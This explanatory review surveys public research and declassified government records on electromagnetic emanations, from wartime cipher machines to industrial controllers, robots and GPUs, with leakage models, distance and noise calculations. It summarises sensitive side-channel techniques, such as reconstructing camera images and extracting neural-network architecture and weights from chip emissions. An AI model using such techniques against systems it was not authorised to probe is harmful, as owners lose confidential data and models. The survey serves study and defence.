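# Electromagnetic emanations from industrial controllers, robots and AI chips: what the public TEMPEST literature shows

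## Why electronic machines give off readable signals

TEMPEST is a US government code name, now in general use, for the study and control of information that leaks by accident from working electronic equipment. All such equipment gives off unintended signals, called emanations, in the form of radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, and disturbances that travel along its power and data wires. Most emanations are only a nuisance, like the crackle a motor causes in a nearby radio. An emanation is compromising if a listener could use it to work out something about the data or task the machine is handling. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines compromising emanations by what they would disclose "if intercepted and analyzed", so a signal can be compromising even when nobody is listening.

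*Tempest / Data Security*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, uses the code name TEMPEST for both the eavesdropping threat and the standards that guard against it, and lists industrial control systems among the places where those standards matter. Alcaras and Gaeng, two specialists at the French defence company Thales, explain that information can escape by radiation through the air or by conduction along a wire. A signal can also take both routes. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of his security textbook, Anderson (2020) points out that radio signals from a computer can get into the mains wiring and travel along it into the building next door.

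Anderson also distinguishes side channels from covert channels. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as emissions, power use or timing, that incidentally reveals information about the computation. A covert channel is a leak that someone creates deliberately, for instance with software that makes a machine transmit. TEMPEST in its usual sense covers accidental leaks, not covert channels.

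### From switching currents to fields

A changing electric current sends out an electromagnetic wave. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (Sayakkara, Le-Khac and Scanlon, 2019) explains that radio transmitters depend on this effect, and that it also causes unwanted radiation from computers, which run on pulses and alternating currents throughout. A digital chip contains densely packed switches called transistors, and each time one flips, a small charge flows into or out of the circuit connected to it. According to *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits* (Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), charging the circuit stores half of the energy that the supply delivers. The other half leaves as heat and radiation, with the chip's metal wiring acting as the antenna. In their model, the radiated part shrinks with the square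 of the charging time, so a circuit that takes twice as long to charge radiates about a quarter as much. They propose slower charging to reduce the radiation, which may not suit designers who want fast chips.

A machine's emissions can reveal more than whether it is on because its currents depend on the work it is doing. The first edition of Anderson's chapter, *Emission Security* (2001), describes this effect in smartcards, the chips in bank cards. Different instructions draw visibly different amounts of power, and in some designs each line of the internal data bus that changes between 0 and 1 shifts the current by several hundred microamps for a fraction of a microsecond. A leakage model is a rule that predicts emission strength from the data or operations.

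The differences can also be much coarser. Sayakkara and colleagues placed an antenna next to an Arduino, a hobbyist controller board, and ran two programs that blinked a light in different patterns. The two traces (recordings of the board's emissions over time) looked completely different, and loading a new program onto the board produced a third pattern. Anderson came across the same effect in 1972 at the Glasgow Schools' Computer Centre, where a radio in the machine room whistled while the computer ran and the whistle varied with the data. Some people used the sound to find faults in their programs.

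Much of the emission from a large modern chip comes from clocks and voltage regulators, which give off signals all the time. The chip's work changes the strength of these signals. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed this in graphics processors (GPUs), the most familiar kind of accelerator (a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks). As a network moved data in and out of the GPU's memory, the background signal strengthened and weakened in step with these transfers.

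A signal's strength is a poor guide to how much information it reveals. Singh and colleagues show a scan of a small microcontroller encrypting data. The spots with the strongest signal were not reliably the ones that revealed most about the encryption key, because the chip was also doing other work.

Cables add to the emissions because a wire of any length can act as an antenna. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) reports that the known passive risk lies mostly with fast digital links at fairly high voltage, such as display cables and USB keyboards, and much less with slow analog signals. By that reasoning, a robot's force sensor that puts out a slowly varying voltage should be far less exposed than its camera, though this is inferred rather than measured.

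A modern motor drive controls its motor by switching the supply into thousands of pulses a second and varying their width (pulse-width modulation). *A Review on Conductive Common-Mode EMI Suppression Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of the interference in the lower part of the spectrum that interference standards cover to the pulse pattern, and most of that in the upper part to the abrupt edges of the pulses. The interference reaches earth through the small stray capacitances between cable, winding and motor frame. If the cable from drive to motor leaves the metal cabinet, it can radiate enough to disturb nearby equipment, according to *Electromagnetic Compatibility of Power Converters* (2016).

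Robot builders know these fields mainly as a source of interference. *The Wheelbot* (2022) describes a small robot that balances on one wheel. The robot does not use its magnetic sensors because the motors next to them were too noisy, even though it has twisted motor cables and shielded data lines. Motors also give off these fields while holding still. An article in the trade magazine Interference Technology notes that a servo motor, the type that holds a set position, keeps working when nothing moves.

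### The parts of a robot as sources

An AI-driven robot, in which neural networks turn sensor readings into movements, contains all of these sources. They differ considerably in what an eavesdropper could learn from them.

The cameras can leak the picture itself. In *EM Eye* (2024), Long, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt recognisable images from the emissions of the short cable between image sensor and processor, at up to 30 centimetres for smartphones and up to 5 metres for dash cams and home cameras. Earlier work on camera emissions had detected only whether a camera was on. The same split between fast digital links and slow analog ones suggests that a robot's other sensors leak anything from some content to almost nothing.

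Emissions from the computing module, which runs the neural networks, can reveal what kind of network is running and how it was built. Xiao and colleagues recovered the sequence and sizes of a network's layers from up to 6 metres away. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe at the chip to extract weights, the learned numbers inside a network, from a Jetson Orin Nano. Robot builders use compact modules of this sort. Neither group recovered the network's inputs or its decisions.

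The motion controller turns a planned movement into commands for each joint, and its emissions can reveal the type of movement. On a factory line, the controller may be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a machine by repeating a short program in a loop. Emissions from the motor drives reveal at least that the machine has power and is active, and perhaps how it is moving. The two sources are hard to separate in the one robot-arm experiment covered here, *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja, 2022). The researchers recorded a small desktop arm with an antenna beside its base, where a motor and the microprocessor sit together, and suspected that most of the signal came from the microprocessor. They could tell movements apart, but they could not tell how heavy the load was or even whether the suction pump was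 on.

The cabling has no information of its own, but it decides how much of everyone else's gets out.

Each of these experiments tested one part or one simple machine. Shah and colleagues controlled their arm from a laptop with pre-set commands and no neural network. The experiments don't show how the emissions of cameras, accelerator and drives would look when all of them run at once in one robot. Noise from the drives in particular could obscure the other signals.

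### Three uses of passive listening

The field got its name and its budgets from eavesdropping. The listener wants information the operator would rather keep secret, such as a picture, the design of a neural network or a warehouse's working routine. Because the operator does not cooperate, the listener has to work with whatever distance and walls the site imposes. People can easily overestimate how often this happens. NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding, but Anderson writes that after the Cold War it emerged that usually nobody had been listening. He had also been driven around an English town to search for such signals, and found this much harder in practice than in theory.

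An owner can also listen to its own machine to catch faults or tampering. The Glasgow radio was an early and very informal example. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot's owner could record its emissions while it works correctly, then watch for drift that might come from bad calibration or malicious software, but they left this for future work. Unlike an eavesdropper, the owner can put a sensor anywhere, can record as many ordinary days as needed, and knows what the machine is supposed to be doing. Forensic investigators, the intended readers of Sayakkara and colleagues, are in close to the same position because they have the seized device.

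Finally, an outside party may want to check a declared activity, as in British television licensing. Owners of a set must pay an annual fee, and vans with direction-finding equipment drove the streets to pick up the stray signal from the tuning circuits of sets in use. The crews only had to establish that a television was on at an address without a licence. An inspector who wanted to confirm that a robot or an accelerator was doing the declared kind of work would need to know much more, and the operator might have a motive to disguise the signal, which television owners had no easy way to do.

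### How to read a reported result

Engineers express signal strength in decibels (dB), a scale based on ratios. Ten decibels means ten times the power, 20 means a hundred times, and 3 means roughly double. Decibels are also often used for the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else the receiver picks up, and for attenuation, which is the loss caused by distance, a wall, a shield or a filter. For voting machines, the Dutch government took a standard under which equipment should be safe from a listener 20 metres away and made it 12 dB stricter. Twelve decibels is about a sixteenfold change in power, and since the power of a radio wave falls with the square of the distance, the safe distance shrinks to a quarter, or 5 metres.

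That square rule holds in the far field, where emissions travel as radio waves. In the near field, closer to the source, the fields are often strong and clean but fall off much more steeply with distance. The boundary depends on the size of the source and the wavelength, as Horvath and colleagues explain. *Advancing Control Electronics for Next-Generation Astronomical Fiber Robotic Positioners* (2026) reports preliminary measurements of a board that drives 42 tiny motors. The board's emissions were at its switching frequency of 20 kilohertz and multiples of that, and they faded rapidly beyond 30 millimetres from its edge. GPUs give off both near-field magnetic signals and radiated ones. The magnetic signals follow the chip's activity closely, but previous studies had to put a sensor within millimetres of the power line to use them. The radiated signals carry for metres but arrive buried in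 noise. A measurement from a probe on a chip is therefore weak evidence of what anyone could learn from across a room.

What a listener can recover depends on preparation as much as distance. In profiling, the listener first records a known device, then compares unknown recordings with it. The alternative is to test guesses against a leakage model, which requires no reference recordings. *Guess My Weight* (2026) notes that most attempts to recover a neural network's weights have used this second approach. Xiao and colleagues instead trained their system on recordings of known networks before applying it to unfamiliar ones. Profiling is easy for a machine's owner, but an eavesdropper has to obtain a similar machine, and a result that depends on profiling the same unit may not hold for another.

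Many experiments are also closed-set tests, in which every answer comes from a fixed list that the classifier (the program that sorts the recordings) was trained on. Shah and colleagues used seven movements and four warehouse routines, so blind guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time for movements and 25 percent for routines. Their classifier reached about 96 percent accuracy on movements at the slowest speed and 77 percent at the fastest. In slides on the camera work, Long (2024) reports over 90 percent for 100 scenes, a harder task because guessing would be right only 1 percent of the time. But a closed-set classifier cannot output "none of these", so it will label an eighth movement as one of the seven, possibly with high confidence. That may be acceptable to an eavesdropper, but it makes the method nearly useless to an inspector looking for undeclared work, because that work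 is not on the list.

So a figure like 96 percent means little alone. Whether it applies to a working robot or a rack of accelerators depends on what the experimenters recovered, which machine it came from, how far away they measured, and how many possible answers they had to choose from.

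## What governments have disclosed about emanations

For about forty years, most of what anyone knew about reading emanations was in classified files. Academic work began to catch up after 1985, when Wim van Eck published his paper on reading computer screens from a distance. US agencies have since released some of the old files, with passages blacked out. These files draw on experience with real code rooms and budgets, which few academics have, but they seldom describe a test fully enough for an outsider to check it.

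### The wartime discovery

The usual source for the early history of TEMPEST is *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an article that the US National Security Agency (NSA) printed in a secret in-house journal in 1972 and partly released in 2007. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names its author as Jeffrey Friedman. Boak (1973) told the same story at greater length in a lecture for newcomers to the agency. The two texts share whole paragraphs almost word for word, so they are not independent accounts, although Boak did have some of the Bell company's own wartime papers to work from.

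During the Second World War the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with the 131-B2 mixer, a device supplied by Bell Telephone that combined each character of the message with a character of secret key. In 1943 a researcher in a Bell laboratory noticed that each time one of these mixers stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (a screen that plots voltage over time) in a distant part of the room. The Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* explains that five relays, or electromagnetic switches, represented each character and did not all operate at the same instant, so the pattern of their pulses revealed the unencrypted character.

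Bell, which had sold the machine as secure, reported the problem to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Officers there doubted that anyone could use such tiny pulses outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up their equipment opposite a Signal Corps code room on Varick Street, New York, with roughly 80 feet (24 metres) between them and their target. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later handed over about 75 percent of the text the code room had been processing.

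Of the disclosed tests, this one is reported most like a proper experiment, with a target, a distance and the share of text recovered. But the NSA history does not explain how the engineers arrived at 75 percent or how much other electrical noise was on the street. The engineers also worked for the machine's manufacturer, so they already knew its workings, which an enemy would have had to learn. And the machine gave off unusually strong signals. Boak writes that components like those it used ran at 60 or 120 volts, while modern chips run at around one volt.

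### Forgotten, then found again

Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair. The Corps instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. The edge of such a zone is only 50 feet from the middle, so an eavesdropper could have repeated the Varick Street test from outside it. After the war the staff went home, the files were scattered or destroyed, and work on the subject stopped for about seven years.

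In 1951 the CIA was experimenting with the same model of mixer and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile (400 metres) down its signal line. American code-security staff then tested their other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. In an early repair, they altered teletypewriters so that all the relays operated at once and each character gave one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike still changed with the character, and analysts could read it quickly.

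Boak also recorded how far some of these signals carried. Ordinary teletypewriters and mixers were hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet (60 metres) through the air. In field tests, the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter that could also punch tape, could typically be read at more than 1,000 feet (300 metres), and in some cases at 3,200 feet (nearly a kilometre), even in a very noisy electrical environment. In another test, testers drove a van carrying receivers away from a building where dozens of machines were running. At about 600 feet, most of the signals had disappeared, but the testers could still read one typing machine that staff were using to prepare maintenance manuals.

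Boak adds that five copies of the same machine could radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and that one machine's emanations could change from day to day with humidity or contact wear. Chips have no contacts to wear out, but any difference between copies would still weaken profiling.

Official rules also give distances, but these are not test results and do not mark where a signal stops being legible. In the early 1950s US authorities told signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, and in 1958 the armed forces settled on 50 feet as the limit for new equipment. Boak calls both figures arbitrary. The first was the largest zone that most stations could manage, and the second gave designers a target.

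### Policy and its costs

US policy took shape slowly. In December 1960 NSA's director wrote to the government's communications security board about *Establishment of a Special Committee on Compromising Emanations* (1960). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara signed a directive in 1964 to carry out a national policy, and according to Boak, NSA's own version did not take effect until June 1966. Meanwhile, engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory found that running the critical parts at very low voltage could cut the detectable range from a theoretical half mile to less than 20 feet. Communications staff feared low voltage would make their equipment unreliable, and almost all of the new cipher machines went into service without the full remedy.

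When auditors next looked, the policy in force was the *National Policy on Control of Compromising Emanations*, dated 16 January 1981, under which federal agencies were to protect classified information against such signals. In an update written that July in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, Boak (1981) thought that his earlier judgement, that the problem was reasonably well in hand, might have been too optimistic. Computer screens had spread through government offices, and testers could read a full screen live from hundreds of yards away. They could show a sceptical manager a photocopy of his own display, which was more persuasive than a chart of signal levels. Boak put the research budget at three to five million dollars a year and the staff at about 250 people across NSA and the armed services. Some test schedules were two years behind.

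In *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (1984), the Department of Defense complained that protective measures imposed on contractors often went far beyond national policy and were driving up costs. It ended these measures for information classified Confidential, the lowest level, and allowed them for information classified Secret only where there was a "clear and compelling requirement."

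In 1986 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined the programme and visited 23 military offices and 23 contractor sites. GAO's *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986) cites an estimate that countermeasures cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Air Force estimated that protection raised the price of equipment by about a quarter, while industry sources said it more than doubled the price.

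The auditors found that four Air Force locations required protected equipment for all classified work without first checking whether the site needed it. A programme office also told a contractor to build a shielded enclosure costing several hundred thousand dollars. After the contractor objected, a specialist assessed the site, and measures costing about $90,000 turned out to be enough. But an Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required inspection. Several military offices assumed that the Defense Investigative Service was setting the requirements for contractors, but it had no authority to reject a non-compliant system, and most of its inspectors lacked the training to test one.

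GAO checked whether the military was following the rules, not whether the measures worked or whether anyone was listening. It left out overseas sites, where the danger was presumably greatest. NSA objected that publishing the report would harm the TEMPEST programme but declined to classify the text, and the auditors replied that the material NSA was worried about was already available from unclassified sources. According to GAO's page on the audit, the Pentagon issued a new directive in February 1990. The directive, which is classified, requires an evaluation before countermeasures above a certain cost are installed.

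### The 2026 memorandum and the request to GAO

The most recent official survey is *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum written for Senator Ron Wyden and dated 27 January 2026. Jaikaran and Benson drew on unclassified and declassified documents and academic papers, and noted that much about the subject remains classified.

The researchers could not find a uniform federal policy for limiting emanations. The Defense and Energy departments both mention TEMPEST in their rules, but the researchers could not tell how widely either department had adopted protective policies or whether it enforced them. Technical specifications for controlling the risk are not public. The 2001 version of the federal standard for cryptographic modules, the units of hardware or software that do encryption, described TEMPEST attacks and named shielding as the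 defence. The current version, from 2019, does not mention TEMPEST.

Jaikaran and Benson are cautious about how much danger emanations pose. They write that the equipment for detecting emanations is easy to buy, but that less is understood about how much skill a successful attack takes or how far laboratory demonstrations apply to real collection. Ordinary hacking usually gives an attacker the data directly. A foreign intelligence service might still prefer to listen from outside, because it would not have to risk discovery by planting a sensor or malicious software.

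They attribute the 1981 policy to the Reagan administration, but the date GAO gives is four days before Reagan took office. They also write that an antenna might pick up a device from as far as a mile away, but the NSA history gives a mile or more only for signals that travel along wires and pipes. For signals through the air, it gives half a mile or more "in some cases".

The memorandum's closest remark to AI hardware is about cloud computing. It suggests that large data centres reduce the risk as a side benefit, since many machines running at once mask one another and the buildings are remote and hardened. It cites no measurements. The idea is plausible for racks of identical processors, but the NSA read one loud machine from its van while dozens of others were running in the same building.

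On 4 March 2026 Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown, the senior minority member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked GAO to look at the subject again. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) published their letter with the memorandum attached. The Office of Congresswoman Shontel Brown's *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026) lists the five things they wanted GAO to review:

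- how large the threat is to government, companies and the public
- how well the government's own defences work
- what further information it could safely release
- whether makers of consumer electronics could add protection, and at what cost
- which policies might help, including a legal requirement for such protection

The letter describes the threat in more alarming terms than the memorandum it relies on. Wyden and Brown call the threat serious and warn that adversaries could use these methods to steal important technologies from US companies. Neither document cites a case of this happening. They name smartphones, computers and computer accessories, but not factory equipment or AI chips. GAO does not appear to have published an answer by early December 2026.

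### Cases outside the laboratory

The evidence in the disclosed cases of suspected eavesdropping is mostly circumstantial. While checking the area around a small code room in Japan in 1962, a US officer found a concealed antenna on a hospital across the street, perhaps 100 feet away. It was gone by the next day. In 1964 Americans discovered more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. According to the NSA history, ordinary microphones planted to record conversation could also pick up machine sounds well enough to exploit, and such microphones had been found in Prague, Budapest and Warsaw too. The released passages contain no account of what, if anything, the listeners recovered.

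At the end of his lecture, Boak estimated that a few American installations, "but very few of them", were probably under attack, and that any success was fragmentary and came at great cost and usually considerable risk. He based his judgment about success on NSA's own attempts to recover information from US sites under field conditions, so it is better evidence than a guess about the enemy. He wrote most of the volume by 1966 and revised it in the early 1970s, when eavesdroppers had far weaker receivers and computers than anyone can buy now. He expected the threat to grow as other weaknesses were fixed.

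The best-documented civilian case is Dutch. In 2006 the minister responsible for elections asked the AIVD, the country's security service, to find out whether an outsider could learn how people voted from the emissions of voting computers. He reported in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2006), that machines made by the company Sdu gave off radiation that carried the image on the voter's screen and could be picked up tens of metres away. DutchNews' *Voting computers banned in 35 districts* (2006) wrongly described the signals as ones used to transmit votes.

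The minister withdrew approval on 30 October, about three weeks before a general election. The ban covered about 1,200 machines, roughly a tenth of the country's voting computers, and affected 35 constituencies, including Amsterdam. It did not cover machines from the rival maker Nedap. *Netherlands*, a case study by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports elections abroad, reports that three of the four Nedap types passed their test and that the fourth was no longer in use. The Netherlands later returned entirely to paper ballots. Emissions were only part of the reason, since NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* describes two inquiries that criticised the government's broader handling of voting technology.

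The Dutch case is unusual because a government tested equipment in public use, announced the result and acted on it within weeks. But this was a test by a security service, and nobody has shown that anyone spied on voters this way. The minister's letter gives a rough distance but no success rate.

No public record or documented field case appears to involve an industrial controller, a robot or an AI accelerator. The NSA history mentions industrial equipment once, and only for comparison. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, even though teletypewriters emitted less interference. NSA took this as a hint that Soviet engineers already knew a teletypewriter's emissions could leak information. By the same reasoning, they saw little to protect in a motor's emissions, but that may not hold for a motor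 controlled by a neural network.

The disclosed records do not mention factories or robots, but this is weak evidence either way, because officials wrote them to protect classified text and had little reason to test a machine tool. The records establish that intelligence agencies recovered readable text and screen images from working equipment, over distances from a street's width to several hundred metres, and that governments spent heavily to prevent it. Most of the figures needed to judge a modern machine are still secret. Testers compare equipment against limit curves, but the current curves are not public, so an outsider cannot tell from a pass how far away a machine's signals could be recovered. Even with full access inside NSA, Boak wrote in 1981 that vulnerabilities "remain easier to define than threat".

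## How leakage is modelled, and what limits a distant listener

The declassified files give distances for teletypewriters and cipher machines, but no way to calculate the distance for an untested machine. To do that, an engineer needs a leakage model and an estimate of how much of the signal reaches the receiver. The open literature mostly uses two leakage models, one based on the number of bits that change inside a chip and the other on the strength of the chip's clock signal.

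### Counting the bits that flip

A chip holds the numbers it is working on as bits in small stores called registers. Overwriting one number with another takes energy for each bit that switches. The number of bits that differ between the two is their Hamming distance, and in the model, the emission rises linearly with this distance.

If a register goes from 1011 to 0110, the first, second and fourth bits flip, so the Hamming distance is 3. If the chip clears the register to 0000 before each write, the number of bits flipped by the write equals the number of 1s in the new value, so writing 0110 flips two bits.

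In *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, Brier, Clavier and Olivier model a chip's power use as W = aH(D ⊕ R) + b. W is the power, D is the new number, R is the old one, and H(D ⊕ R) is the Hamming distance between them. The factor a sets the scale, and b covers the rest of the power use, including noise.

Even a perfect measurement shows only how many bits flipped, not the new value. If a register started at 1011 and three bits flipped, the new value could be 0000, 0101, 0110 or 1100. More recordings narrow the choice. Attackers targeting an encryption chip record it while it handles data they know, guess part of the secret, and check whether the number of flips implied by the guess rises and falls with the measurements. On a variety of chips, Brier and colleagues often found correlations from 60 percent to more than 90 percent between predicted flips and measured power. An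 attacker can therefore use the Hamming-distance model to recover data values, such as an encryption key or a network's weights, but only if they can predict part of what the chip is doing.

The formula also assumes that a rising bit adds as much to the signal as a falling one. Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater (2007), in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, found that this is not quite true, and that the difference is clearer in emissions than in power use. Rising and falling bits drive current in opposite directions, so a probe above the data lines of a small microcontroller recorded peaks of opposite sign. In the toy case, one bit rises and two fall, so the sum is −1 instead of 3. The researchers found the right spot for the probe by opening the chip's package and examining the chip under a microscope. More than a centimetre away, the emissions looked much like the chip's total power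 use, so a listener across the room should expect, at best, one sum for the whole chip.

### A steady signal that swells and fades

The other model describes the signals from clocks and voltage regulators, which have a steady frequency but vary in strength with the chip's work. Its formula is s(t) = A(t)cos(2πft), where f is the signal's frequency and A(t) is its strength at time t. AM radio stations send speech the same way.

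Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, measured signals from several computers, without shielding, in a city with hundreds of radio stations nearby. They made each computer alternate between two kinds of work at a chosen rate, then looked for signals whose strength changed in step. The computers gave off thousands of steady signals, but only a few responded. The strongest of these came from voltage regulators, memory clocks and memory refresh, the regular rewriting that keeps memory chips from losing their contents. The regulators ran at roughly 200 to 500 kilohertz, and their signals varied with the power drawn by the parts they supplied. Since the processor cores and the memory often have separate regulators at different frequencies, a listener could follow the power use of each. The processor clocks gave off only weak signals, which did not change with the processor's activity.

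If the work alternates g times a second, the strength of a signal at frequency f varies as A(t) = 1 + m·cos(2πgt), where m is the depth of the change. Multiplying A(t) by the signal, cos(2πft), shows that a listener receives the original signal at f and two weaker copies at f − g and f + g. In one recording in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals* (Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu, 2017), a regulator's signal at 382 kilohertz had copies at about 359 and 405 kilohertz, so the work was alternating about 23,000 times a second.

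That is the rhythm of the operations, which can identify a program. Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Profiling*, used the spikes that repeating loops leave in the spectrum to work out which parts of a program had run and when, without touching the machine. But the rhythm does not reveal whether a register held 0110 or 1100. Similarly, Kuhn (2003), in *Compromising Emanations*, a study of computer displays, notes that the motors in a laser printer emit strongly, and that their emissions might reveal that another page is coming but contain none of the printed text. By the same logic, a robot's drives could reveal when an arm moves but not why.

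The two models overlap, because enough flipping bits will also change A(t). In their work on extracting weights from GPUs, Horvath and colleagues found that the memory clock radiated much more strongly than the GPU's core clock. But they suggested that the core clock carried traces of the weights, because it runs closer to the data. A listener who picks the strongest signal may therefore learn the timing of the chip's activity rather than the data it is processing.

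### Distance

Engineers don't agree on where the near field ends. In the electronics trade magazine EDN (2001), Charles Capps of the car-parts maker Delphi describes a conversation in which four engineers gave four different answers. The usual answer is the wavelength divided by 2π, or about a sixth of a wavelength. It comes from the equations for a small source, whose field has three parts that fall off as the inverse of the distance, of its square and of its cube. The inverse-cube part dominates close to the source, and only the inverse-distance part matters far away. The inverse-distance and inverse-square parts are equal at the usual boundary.

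At 500 kilohertz, where motor electronics and voltage regulators both emit, the wavelength is 600 metres and the near field extends about 95 metres, so an eavesdropper outside a factory fence is probably still in the near field of the drives. At 2.5 gigahertz, a typical GPU clock frequency, the wavelength is 12 centimetres and the near field extends about 2 centimetres, so an eavesdropper standing next to a GPU is beyond the near field of its clock.

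In the near field of a magnetic source, such as a loop of current in a drive, doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth and the power to a sixty-fourth, a loss of 18 dB. In the far field, the loss is only 6 dB. Suppose a drive's signal and a GPU clock's signal are equally strong 1 metre from their machines. At 32 metres, which is five doublings, the GPU clock's signal, in the far field, has lost 30 dB, a factor of a thousand, while the drive's signal, still in the near field, has lost 90 dB, a factor of a billion. The drive's signal starts to fade as slowly as the GPU's only beyond 95 metres, and by then it has lost nearly 120 dB.

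Zajic and colleagues checked both kinds of fall-off on a small processor, with nothing else running on its board. At 70 to 215 kilohertz they expected the pure cube law, but their measurements instead fitted a mixture of the square and cube terms, which means a loss of between 12 and 18 dB per doubling of distance. At about 1 and 2.6 gigahertz the 6 dB rule fitted well, and the signals that followed the processor's activity were still detectable at 3 metres. Those signals came from a program built to alternate repeatedly between two instructions, which makes them far easier to detect than signals from ordinary software.

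The small-source calculation does not hold for long cables. Kuhn's appendix shows that the magnetic field around a very long straight wire falls in inverse proportion to distance, so a listener close to a long motor cable could lose 6 dB per doubling of distance instead of 18. The return current in a neighbouring wire cancels much of this field, but not the part produced by current that returns through the earth. Wires also carry signals directly. Kuhn cites a small study of New York homes in which signals between 1 and 60 megahertz lost about 10 dB on average between two sockets on the same circuit, and 40 dB between circuits. These figures can't be assumed to hold in a factory, but they suggest why a drive's signal might travel better along the mains than through the air.

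Horvath and colleagues calculated that a GPU's far field began about 1 centimetre from the chip, but doubted this figure because the chip may not be the part that radiates. For sources larger than a wavelength, a common rule puts the boundary at 2D²/λ, where D is the source's size and λ the wavelength. If 30 centimetres of circuit board were acting as the antenna, the boundary would be about 1.5 metres away. Between the small-source boundary and this one, the waves are already travelling but their pattern still changes with distance, so a reading at half a metre is an unreliable basis for predicting one at 10 metres.

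Buildings and the ground add further losses. In published measurements that Kuhn collected at mobile-phone frequencies, signals lost about 4 dB through a double plasterboard wall, 7 dB through a concrete-block wall and 12 to 16 dB through floors. One model for offices at 900 megahertz gives a loss of about 10 dB per doubling of distance, compared with 6 dB in free space. For frequencies below 30 megahertz, *Propagation Model and Interference Range Calculation for Inductive Systems* (1999), a report by CEPT, Europe's association of telecoms regulators, uses a loss near the ground of 6 dB per doubling at first and 12 dB further out.

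The noise competing with the signal also varies from place to place. According to survey figures that Kuhn quotes, the average business district is about 23 dB noisier than a quiet rural site at 1 megahertz. A factory floor full of drives could well be noisier still, and most of that noise would be at the low frequencies where the target drive emits.

### Repetition

A listener who cannot get closer to a repeating signal can record it for longer, line up the repeats and add them together. Adding N repeats multiplies the signal's voltage by N and its power by N². The noise differs from one repeat to the next and partly cancels, so its power grows only by a factor of N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of N, which is 10 dB for ten repeats and 40 dB for 10,000.

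Repeats extend a listener's range much more in the far field than in the near field. In the far field, the signal falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, so 10,000 repeats let the listener stand 100 times further away. In the near field of a magnetic source, it falls by 60 dB, and the same number of repeats extends the range less than fivefold. Doubling the distance takes four repeats in the far field and 64 in the near field.

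Averaging works well on computer screens because they redraw the same picture dozens of times a second. Kuhn calculated that averaging 1,024 redraws takes about 12 seconds and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 30 dB. The picture has to stay still, and the listener has to match the screen's timing so closely that the first and last redraws line up to within half a pixel. When Kuhn wrote, slight drift in graphics cards' clocks limited a manually tuned receiver to averaging fewer than about a thousand redraws, but he expected cheaper memory and computing power to ease that limit.

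A PLC runs the same program repeatedly, so a listener can record many passes quickly. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, 10,000 passes take under two minutes. But each pass reads the sensors again, and some passes take a different branch of the program and last slightly longer. Averaging the recorded passes preserves the general shape of the program, which they share, but smooths away the sensor readings. An owner who averages passes to look for faults would also smooth away any fault that appears in only one pass.

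Robot cycles are slow. An arm that repeats a movement every 10 seconds needs about 28 hours to complete 10,000 repetitions, and its feedback control corrects the movement a little differently each time, so the recordings will not line up exactly. A listener interested only in the broad outline of a movement can tolerate some misalignment. An AI-driven robot that plans each reach from what its camera sees may have no repeating cycle at all.

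A robot's vision network typically runs the same layers in the same order on every camera frame. Averaging recordings over many frames therefore makes the timing of the layers clearer but blurs anything that depends on the picture, so repetition reveals much more about the network's design than about what the robot is looking at. Recovering the weights takes recordings with different inputs, which the listener must know in order to test guesses about the weights against each recording. An experimenter can supply those inputs, but a passive eavesdropper usually can't.

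The repeats can differ slightly. Kuhn points out that neighbouring lines on a laser-printed page are nearly the same, so a listener could add them up in groups of 16, gain 12 dB, and still read the text. A listener might be able to do something similar with a robot's camera pointed at a still workbench, since successive frames would differ little.

### A ceiling on the rate

The Shannon–Hartley formula, C = B log₂(1 + SNR), gives the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information. C is that rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, not in decibels.

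*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives an example with a band 1 gigahertz wide and a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 dB, which means the noise is about 1.6 million times as powerful as the signal. The logarithm in the capacity formula is then a little under one millionth, and multiplying it by a billion hertz gives about 900 bits per second, or roughly 1 kilobit. If the signal were as strong as the noise, the same band could carry a billion bits per second, so the result holds only for one receiver position and one level of noise.

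Repeating each message 10,000 times raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 40 dB, but the message then takes 10,000 times as long to arrive, so repetition does not overcome the limit.

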